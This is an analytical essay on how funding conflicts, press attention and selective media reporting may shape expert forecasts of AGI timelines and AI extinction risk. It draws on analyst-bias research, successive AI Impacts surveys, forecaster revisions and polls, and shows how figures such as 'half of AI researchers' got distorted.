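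Michaely and Womack faced that problem too. A bank may win a company's business because it honestly thinks more highly of the company than its rivals do, and its analysts may grow attached to a company they helped to sell. But the underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which suggests a favour, since that is when a client most needs help. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between honest overvaluation and a strategic favour to the client, and 23 chose the favour, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are notable because they reflect badly on their own profession, but a poll of 26 people can't establish what the analysts believed.

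*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their favourable research credibly signalled good inside news that companies found too risky to communicate directly because of their legal liability. The argument may be a reason to tolerate the conflict in the market as a whole, but it is harder to reconcile with the poor returns of the shares those analysts recommended.

Looking only at a bank's existing clients can also miss some of the pressure on its analysts. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that a bank may want business from a company that doesn't yet employ it. Similarly, a researcher with no grant from a safety funder, or no job at a lab, may hope for one.

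### Coverage and silence

Employers can also influence published opinion by choosing what their experts work on, without changing what those experts think. Michaely and Womack cite a press report that the brokerage Paine Webber forced one of its top analysts to start covering Ivax, a company whose stock it had sold to clients and whose share price was falling. Even if the analyst then wrote what he thought, the firm had chosen the subject. The grant for the AI Impacts survey may be a milder example.

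*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania that found self-serving views of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards. To decide what is fair, negotiators have to choose which other districts are comparable, and there is no neutral list. AGI forecasters make the same kind of choice when they decide which past changes to compare AGI with, as the sceptics and worried experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. A forecaster's employer could make one comparison feel more natural than another without anyone noticing.

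Analysts can also withhold negative opinions. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts made only three "sell" recommendations in Michaely and Womack's sample, and none came from an underwriter. An investor who averaged the published opinions would have been too optimistic even if every one of them had been honest.

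Forecasts could go wrong in the same way. If a sponsor paid for four careful surveys that put AGI at 2036, 2040, 2048 and 2056, the average would be 2045. If the sponsor published only the first two, the public would see an average of 2038, even though no respondent was biased or lied. A public register of planned surveys would reveal the problem, but asking experts about their conflicts of interest wouldn't.

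### How well the comparison fits AGI

Some features of AGI forecasting should make bias worse. In the forensic experiment, the more subjective instrument produced the larger bias, and a date for AGI depends even more on personal judgement than a risk score does. Forecasters also get poor feedback. Babcock and colleagues think that litigants would need to lose many trials before they blamed their own predictions instead of unfair judges. Forecasters can learn from short-range questions about test scores, but AGI will arrive at most once.

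AI researchers' prior opinions, on the other hand, may make them less prone to this bias than Spamann's students. The students had first seen their case within the past hour or week, while many AI researchers had been thinking about AGI for years before anyone offered them a job. According to Autor, the 1995 design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that's right, someone like Shane Legg, who was predicting AGI by 2028 years before Google bought DeepMind, should be fairly resistant. However, he would still have to interpret each new result as an employee, so his resistance may weaken over time.

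The bigger difficulty is that an AI researcher, unlike a lawyer, may not know which answer helps her employer, especially when estimating extinction risk. Employees who disagree about what is good for the company could be biased in different directions. Their median might then barely move, and a comparison of medians would not show that their individual forecasts had become less reliable.

Within a company, a chief executive regularly argues the company's case, while an engineer filling in an anonymous survey does not. The experiments therefore suggest a larger bias among leaders and spokespeople than among ordinary staff. The existing survey data and the leaders' early dates for AGI fit this, though selection and inside knowledge could also explain them.

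Courts try to manage bias by hearing both sides, and AI also has funders with opposing interests. But averaging two biased experts' forecasts only helps when they err in opposite directions. If company staff and safety grantees both give dates three years too early, so is the average. The two groups are more likely to err in opposite directions on extinction risk, so averaging their forecasts should work better for risk than for timelines.

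LEAP could easily repeat the weakness-listing experiment by asking a random half of its panellists to write down the best reasons their AGI forecast might be wrong before they give it. If the gap between company staff and academics shrank in that half, as the gap between plaintiffs and defendants did, one-sided reading of the evidence would be a likely cause. If the gap stayed the same, inside knowledge or long-held differences in outlook would become more plausible explanations.

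### How large an effect to expect

In the lawsuit experiments, plaintiffs' predictions were nearly double those of defendants. If both sides had moved from a neutral estimate by the same proportion, each would have been off by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). As a rough guide, the same factor would turn a neutral extinction risk of 5% into 3.5% or 7%, and a neutral forecast of AGI in 20 years into 14 or 28 years.

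Differences of that size would matter, but they are much smaller than the largest disagreements among AI forecasters. In the 2023 project, the worried experts' final risk estimate was more than 160 times that of the sceptics. A company leader who in 2026 expects AGI in 2029 predicts a wait of three years, about an eighth of the 24 years implied by the LEAP median expert's date of 2050, although the two probably mean different things by AGI. A twofold bias would leave most of both gaps unexplained. The two biased dates above are 14 years apart, slightly less than the 17 years by which the answer format alone moved the HLMI date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

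The most reasonable guess is that sincere bias makes the private forecasts of ordinary researchers with opposing interests differ by less than a factor of two, and possibly not at all. Any such bias would probably lead company staff to forecast somewhat earlier dates and somewhat lower risk, and safety grantees to forecast earlier dates and higher risk. The direction is more certain for the grantees, because their incentives on both questions are clearer. Leaders' public statements could be further off, because they reflect strategy as well as sincere bias.

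These figures are all rough, and nobody knows whether a bias measured in dollars carries over in the same proportion to probabilities or years. Participants in the lawsuit experiment stood to gain a few dollars or part of a course grade, while an early employee of a successful AI company may own shares worth millions. No experiment has tested stakes that large.

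## Whether press attention changes what experts forecast

Comparing answers to the same question before and after a burst of coverage is a better test of its effect than comparing company staff with academics, because news about AI reaches forecasters no matter who pays them. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in all four of its surveys. Between the second, in the summer of 2022, and the third, in October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In the same period, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both the letter and the statement got wide publicity.

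### Four surveys since 2016

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait | 50% chance of FAOL | Wait | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years | 5% ("extremely bad" outcomes) |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years | 5% ("extremely bad" outcomes) |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years | 5% ("extremely bad" outcomes and extinction-level risk) |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years | 10% (extinction-level risk) |

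The dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 results come from Portfolio. The 2022 date for HLMI also appears as 2059, the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, which was statistically significant (p = 0.0001) among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. The answer format doesn't explain it either, because even respondents who used the format that produces later dates forecast a shorter wait in 2023 than respondents to both formats combined did in 2022.

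Researchers changed their minds, but either the press coverage or the AI systems could have been the reason. They didn't need the press to learn about ChatGPT, since they could try it themselves.

The next wave of forecasts fits an explanation based on the AI systems themselves slightly better than one based on press attention. The HLMI date moved another five years earlier by December 2024. But according to a Bloomberg article reported by Insider.gr, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before September 2026, while attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. This is weak evidence because AI in general stayed in the news.

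The FAOL dates moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly moved. No obvious news event explains this, which is a reason for caution about the whole series. Publicity might even have kept the HLMI date stable. Grace says that her first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so some researchers in 2022 may have remembered its HLMI date and given a similar one.

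### Thirteen years for HLMI, one year for single tasks

Grace and colleagues also asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a new song that passes for a famous artist's. On average, the date by which each task had a 50% chance of being feasible moved only 1.0 year earlier. This looks like a sign of press influence, because the coverage was about superhuman machines rather than specific tasks. A researcher swayed by it might bring forward their general forecast but not their forecasts for specific tasks.

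Most of the contrast is arithmetic, however. Between the two surveys the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. If a wait of *W* years shrinks by 36% while one year passes, the date moves earlier by:

0.36 × W − 1 years

That comes to about 13 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, close to the actual changes of 13 and 48. It comes to 1.2 years for a task that was six years away and 2.6 years for one that was ten years away. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. The task dates may therefore have moved proportionally somewhat less than HLMI, but the difference is much smaller than 13 to 1. The list also included tasks that AI had arguably mastered already, whose dates could not move much.

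The task forecasts are slight evidence against a general change of mood. Dates moved earlier for 21 tasks but later for 11, whereas general excitement might be expected to move all of them earlier. Some of the 11 later dates could be noise, since the 2022 survey had only about a quarter as many respondents.

Forecasts for specific tasks and for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had already diverged before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared a 2019 survey with the 2016 one. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060. (The paper used a different method of averaging for both surveys, which is why its 2016 date for HLMI isn't 2061.) So a surge in media coverage isn't needed to explain a large gap between the two kinds of forecast.

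A longer comparison gives the press explanation a bit more support. Researchers in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 original tasks, yet their HLMI date was 14 years earlier. Later dates for specific tasks would not normally be a reason to expect a machine that can do everything sooner. One good explanation is that GPT-4 could do many different things without separate training for each, which is a reason to expect general AI sooner even if robots still can't fold laundry. Researchers could have learned that from the press or from using GPT-4.

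### Extinction risk stayed at 5%, then rose

The median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2023, the same as in 2022 and in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports. This suggests that the open letters did not frighten researchers, since fear should have raised their estimates. Even researchers who had thought little about the subject, and who were presumably the most easily swayed by the news, did not give a higher median for extinction-level risk.

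Researchers' views on an intelligence explosion, a scenario behind many of the public warnings, didn't change either. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher thought there was about an even chance that the argument for it was correct. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

The median forecast of extinction-level risk then doubled to 10% in December 2024, when coverage of catastrophe had faded, according to Bloomberg. A simple press effect would have raised forecasts while coverage was high. Coverage could still have had a delayed effect if researchers took a year to absorb the arguments.

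But the rise in the median probably overstates how much forecasts changed, because people choose round numbers. The mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can also hide a change, since coverage in 2023 could have moved many researchers from 1% to 3% without changing the median.

Attention can also lower a risk estimate, as it did for some of the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. This is sensible, since people are more likely to deal with a problem they have noticed. In the AI Impacts survey, alarm at faster progress could have raised estimates while relief at the public response lowered them. The two effects could have cancelled out, leaving the median at 5% even if the news affected many people.

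### The same people, asked again

Each AI Impacts wave reaches mostly new authors, so part of any change in forecasts could come from who answered. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing again to all 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and matched 49 of them to the earlier answers. In three years, the date by which that group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

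The 14-year shift is about as large as the one in 2023, but in the opposite direction. With only 49 people, it wasn't statistically significant, and the separate samples from 2016 and 2019 showed almost no change. The shift might be chance, or these 49 people might have become more sceptical for reasons that wouldn't show up in a fresh sample. AI Impacts could learn more by matching the answers of anyone who responded in both 2022 and 2023, because ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

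The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel, which is larger and more recent, the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice. On a ten-point scale, 74% gave a second answer within one point of their first, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

The panel's public respondents moved least, by an average of 0.07 points, about a third as far as the experts, and superforecasters moved most. The public's small shift counts against the idea that the press drives forecasts, because members of the public have few other sources of information about AI, though it counts less if many of them don't follow AI news. Superforecasters have a record of revising well when evidence changes, so we would expect their larger shift if the evidence had really changed.

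### Named forecasters who moved both ways

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 sets of forecasts, most of them from individuals, made between 2023 and April 2026. FutureSearch, which sells AI research and forecasting tools, included its own forecast. The milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

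From 2023 to 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are the most useful cases. *AI 2027* made them much better known in April 2025, yet by the end of that year they had moved their AGI forecasts to later dates. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters stick to the dramatic claims that made them famous.

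Forecasters mostly attribute their revisions to models and measurements. The AI Futures Project gave later dates in December 2025 in significant part because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. This was a change in the model's assumptions, not a response to a product launch or headline. The group's second-quarter update for 2026 made the dates only slightly earlier, and the sharp move came only in November, after METR had estimated Anthropic's pace. Forecasters can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but a shift that follows one measurement is hard to attribute to press coverage.

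FutureSearch has a looser explanation for the whole group, which is that forecasts got earlier when ChatGPT was the main story, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were, and earlier again with Anthropic's rise. This may be right, but the press writes most about whichever company is doing well, so the explanation doesn't separate the effect of releases from the effect of coverage. The chart can't either, because it rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so a revision made a week before a release would look the same as one made a week after.

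These forecasters also read one another, so a shared swing may be partly one person's revision that others copied. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since any expected change should already be in the current forecast, yet the writer of the FutureSearch article feels that he roughly knows which way he will move next. Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that people react too slowly to evidence or wait until others revise too. Both can happen without press coverage, but forecasters could well be learning from headlines that everyone else is revising.

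### The news peak of September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, similar incidents at other developers, the release of Astra and Jacob Coxon's resignation made news between late July and September 2026. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg suggested that these two months might be remembered as when fears about AI entered the public consciousness.

Several researchers then gave risk figures in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Geoffrey Irving put the risk at 50%, with no time limit. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

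These figures can't show that anyone's forecast changed without the same person's earlier estimate, made under the same conditions. The news may only have prompted people who were already worried to speak. Paul Christiano's warning, as Chivers reports it, does describe a change, since he "now" sees a meaningful risk of losing control. But the break-ins had happened only weeks before, and they were evidence as well as news. An expert who became more worried after reading about them might have been responding sensibly to that evidence.

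A survey from after the peak also seems to show more concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In December 2024, only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% preferred faster progress. Someone could want frontier companies to slow down without wanting slower progress everywhere, so we can't use the two questions to measure how far opinion moved.

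Portfolio argues that the September headlines reflected a worry that surveys had been measuring for years, and the dates support this. The AI Impacts median of 10% was already 21 months old when the headlines appeared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The September news can't have influenced these judgments. The experts' threshold for "catastrophic" included $100 billion in losses, however, which is far below extinction.

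### An hour of argument at Harvard

The most direct evidence about exposure comes from a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which Greg Kestin and Nate Soares describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and offered counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them estimated the risk both before and after the event.

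| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. Newcomers gained the most confidence. They started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so the difference between them and the experts appeared during the event.

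The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and few of them were experts. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Respondents answered the second survey right after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a month.

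The result for experts comes from ten people, two of whom changed their answers. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew "a great deal" (22%), there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Experts may therefore respond no differently from other well-read people.

Still, the pattern is plausible. Arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. This fits the 2023 project, in which eight weeks of debate between worried experts and sceptics did little to bring their views closer. But an expert on machine learning can be new to arguments about extinction. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey hadn't thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For them, a burst of coverage might work more like the Harvard talk than like another week of debate between people who already know the arguments.

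### Fame and accuracy

Press attention might also harm the forecasts of the people who receive it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts most in demand from the media were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

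He also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas and qualified their claims. The first group make better media guests because they give a clear story and a bold prediction, so the media may reward people who were already overconfident. Fame could also cause overconfidence, if experts who have defended a prediction on television find it harder to abandon. A correlation between fame and error fits both explanations, and telling them apart requires forecasts each person made before becoming well known.

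Tetlock's finding may not apply to AI. He could score his experts because he made them give probabilities for events whose outcomes would soon be known. FutureSearch notes that most conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. The forecasters in its chart, unlike Tetlock's pundits, publish precise medians and revise them, so their record can't be used to judge whether famous people in AI are overconfident. Kokotajlo kept revising his forecasts after he became famous, but he is only one example.

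A reasonable test could start with the predictions about 2025 that Epoch AI scored. Someone could count how often each participant had appeared in the press before making their predictions, then check whether the prominent ones were less accurate or gave ranges that were too narrow. Repeating this each year would show whether people became less accurate after becoming famous or already were.

### Measuring the effect of news volume

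No one seems to have directly tested whether press attention changes expert forecasts. The obvious study would compare the weekly number of news stories about AI with a forecast that changes often, such as the Metaculus community's date for AGI. A correlation wouldn't be enough to show that coverage changes forecasts, because a powerful new model changes both. The study would need weeks in which either coverage or the forecast moved without the other.

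A resignation is a good way to test whether press attention changes forecasts, because it can dominate the news without revealing any new technical result. If the Metaculus date moved after Coxon's post, coverage would be a likely cause, but Astra had come out only the week before and could also explain the change. The opposite test uses a technical measurement that few newspapers report. METR's result for Mythos came out three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed. If enough panellists answered in those three days, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare their forecasts with the earlier ones.

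An experiment could isolate the effect of press attention more cleanly. AI Impacts has already run a casual survey that showed about 500 people an argument that AI is risky. In its next survey of researchers, it could randomly assign a third of respondents to see a page of recent headlines, a third to see a table of recent test results without commentary, and a third to see nothing. If the headlines changed forecasts as much as the test results did, despite containing no technical information, press attention would have an effect of its own. The researchers would already have seen much of both, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a year of coverage.

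## Which forecasts the press reports and how the figures change

Company leaders are a tiny minority of AI experts, but they get a large share of the space in AI news. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. They found that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior executives. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles.

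The Reuters Institute has described its 33% figure in two ways. Its later article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives the figure as industry's share of unique sources, not of articles. The two shares can differ because an executive who appears in 30 articles counts as only one unique source.

| Coverage | Sample | Company voices |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2018 | Six outlets, eight months | 33% of articles, or of unique sources |
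| New York Times, January–March 2024 | One newspaper | 67% of people quoted |
| Worldwide, 2025 | 12,000 articles | Chief executives: 43% of "top commentator groups" |
| Worldwide, January–June 2026 | 6,006 articles | Chief executives: almost half of commentator voices |

The four rows of the table count different things, so they don't show a trend. The New York Times figure, from Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers anyone who works in commercial technology. Some of those people presumably appeared in the newspaper because the article was about their company. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

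The last two rows come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage and advises communications departments. Its 43% figure has also been reported in different ways. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes it as chief executives' share of the top commentator groups. Marketing-Interactive presents it as their share in amplifying the benefits of AI, ahead of academics (26%) and regulators (20%). It can't be a share of articles, because Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that chief executives appear in just over one article in ten. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman got 33% of the coverage in 2025, Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%.

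Heavy use of company sources could make AGI seem closer than most experts think, even if every quotation is accurate, because company leaders' dates for human-level AI are about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' median. But these studies count speakers, not forecasts, and a chief executive quoted about a new product may not mention AGI. A direct test would be to collect every article that gives an AGI date and record who gave it, when, and for which milestone.

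The tone of coverage seems to vary with the choice of sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US daily newspapers, found more positive coverage when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This may be because reporters use a single source for minor product news, which would be upbeat anyway. Overall, the three newspapers were cautious and wrote more about present uses than about speculative futures, so the charge that the press spreads hype doesn't apply to the whole press.

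In 2025 a team that had surveyed AI researchers complained that the range of views in the field was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). News stories that do include researchers can wrongly present the main split as one between companies and researchers. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), from the news agency AFP, contrasts company leaders who say AGI is imminent with researchers who see marketing spin. In surveys, though, researchers who work at companies mostly answer like academics, and the bigger gap is between leaders and researchers.

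### How much of the coverage is about risk

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured how often the press reports different harms from AI. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 12,385 that described at least one harm and to sort the harms into seven categories. Of the US articles that described a harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered failures and limits of AI systems.

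The last category includes warnings about extinction along with everyday complaints, such as chatbots with weak guardrails. Its share was highest in Israel, at 21.4%. Only 40% of the collected articles described any harm, so the category appeared in at most about 9% of all collected articles (0.4 × 21.4%), and extinction in fewer. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the eligible articles, partly because of paywalls, so coverage in paywalled outlets may differ.

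The "AI safety" category also meant different things in different outlets. Right-leaning US outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems. These are examples rather than counts, but they suggest that, depending on the outlet, a reader could see plenty of "AI safety" coverage without reading about extinction.

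Extinction also ranks behind other subjects in newer figures. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), CARMA's report on the first half of 2026, tracks 16 recurring storylines. The four most common were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was not among them. Optimistic coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, but mainly because of concerns about cybercrime, misinformation, jobs and war. The data stop in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the September resignations, so extinction probably got more attention later in the year than these figures suggest.

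The press was already covering fears of losing control of AI five years before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a 2017 analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about loss of control and growing hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

### How "half of those who answered" became "half of AI researchers"

In 2022 AI Impacts asked some of its 738 respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 160 people answered, and the median was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more.

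In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, used the result in a widely watched talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*. Their slide stated that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. The slide presented the answers of about 80 respondents as the view of half of all AI researchers. It also left out "disempowerment", which a respondent might consider much likelier than extinction.

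Later that month Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill, and We're Out of Blue Pills*. The essay restored the mention of disempowerment but made three other changes. It gave the number of people surveyed as over 700, which was the total for the whole survey. It described the respondents as academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, when AI Impacts had invited anyone who published at two conferences. It also attributed the danger to future AI systems in general. AI Impacts had asked a separate group about AI in general, and that group's median was only 5%, so the essay combined the wording of that question with the result of the question about loss of control.

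The essay's claim was still close to a third result from the same survey, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another 25% gave that outcome no chance. A writer could have reported the 25% figure with equal accuracy, but it never became well known.

Later surveys asked many more people.

| Survey | Outcome | Gave at least 10% |
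|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extinction-level, from loss of control | At least half of about 160 |
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" | 48% |
| 2023 | Extinction-level, from loss of control | 51% of 661 |
| 2023 | Extinction-level, from any AI advances | 47% of 1,321 |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" | 38% |
| December 2024 | Extinction-level | 51% |

Chance could move a 50% result by about eight points in either direction with 160 answers, and by about four with 661. The later waves therefore remove most of the doubt about the small sample, and "about half of the researchers who answered" is now a fair summary for extinction-level risk. It's less fair for "extremely bad" outcomes, where the share fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023. "Half of AI researchers" is still a guess, because most of the people AI Impacts invites don't reply.

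Attempts to debunk the claim can also go wrong. Katja Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts responds to the objection that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. In 2023, only about a quarter of respondents received the version about extinction within 100 years, but nearly all the rest answered one of two very similar versions. Someone who read only the first line of the results could easily have missed the other two versions.

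### *AI 2027* and the date 2034

Dates are even easier to misreport than percentages, because a headline has room for a year but not for the event it refers to or when the forecast was made. Accurately reported dates can also mislead. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that its HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the forecast date was only two years earlier.

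*AI 2027* had a similar problem. Its title gave the year Daniel Kokotajlo thought most likely for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives 15% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028 and smaller amounts to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028 because the total first passes 50% that year. A journalist who wrote that Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027 was following the title the authors chose.

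On 12 October 2026, the website Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which says that Kokotajlo changed his median AGI date from 2027 to 2034 in January. But later the article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| At the publication of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
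| January 2026, according to Voss | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 update | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |

Kokotajlo did move his dates later during 2025. But Voss presents the January figures as Kokotajlo's current view, and by October they were out of date. Kokotajlo's group had published an update in April that moved his coding date about a year and a half earlier. The update also gives his previous coding date as late 2029, so the "early 2030s" may have come from the group's model or from a colleague.

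Much of the article's other evidence is older still. Apart from some benchmark results from September 2026, it relies on a prediction from December 2025 that progress would stall, a survey from March 2025, remarks from January 2025, and a 2024 comment that had started circulating again. Each item may be accurate, but together they make it look as though experts had just become sceptical. Less than a month later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates.

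This article shows how the mistake happens, though one article on a small site can't show how common it is. A forecaster postponing a predicted doomsday is an easier story to write than a technical update that reverses part of the delay. If other outlets choose stories the same way, readers will hear about a forecaster's most surprising revision and miss the next one.

### Polls that newsrooms run themselves

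A media outlet can also produce its own numbers, and the main advantage is speed. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its December 2024 results. Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and other outlets reported the answers within about a month.

The same results led to different headlines. The first figure Playtech gives is the almost 40% of researchers who wanted to slow frontier AI development. Sandle, almost certainly writing about the same poll, leads with the more than half who favoured slowing or stopping it. Both are correct, because 39.2% wanted to slow development and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. About a quarter preferred the current pace.

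Those percentages correspond to about 40 and 16 people. Even in a random sample of this size, the combined 55% would have a margin of error of about ten points, so "more than half" might not hold among researchers in general. The sample was also far from random. Everyone had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, but Playtech doesn't say how many people Cybernews invited. About 44% of participants were in Europe and only 21% in North America, where most of the leading labs are.

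An editor could alarm readers by reporting that 64% of the researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, or reassure them by reporting that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and only 9.7% an extremely negative one. The researchers also disagreed about the main source of danger over the next ten years. 38% were most worried about misuse by people, and 20% about AI systems with goals their designers didn't intend. Playtech reports all these figures and warns that the poll isn't a scientific consensus, but most people who see a headline won't read that far.

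Larger polls of the public have a different limitation. In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report, says that between 45% and 51% in each country favoured a pause in AI development. On average, 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The margin of error was only 2.2 points, far smaller than in the Cybernews poll, but as IRTAFAX itself points out, the answers measure public fear rather than the chance of extinction. The poll also followed weeks of alarming news. If a later article cites "a poll of 12,000 people" next to a poll of researchers, readers may take the bigger sample as stronger evidence about AI, when it is only stronger evidence about public opinion.

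### Chatbots that repeat the figure

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction-level risk from AI advances, five times at each model's reasoning settings. The median answer was 10.0%. Answers from the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers.

Kauk warns against treating the models' answers as independent judgements, although a reporter could describe the result as 241 AI systems agreeing with the experts. The models had no web access, but their training data probably included published surveys and articles about them, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. He argues that chatbots may therefore convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

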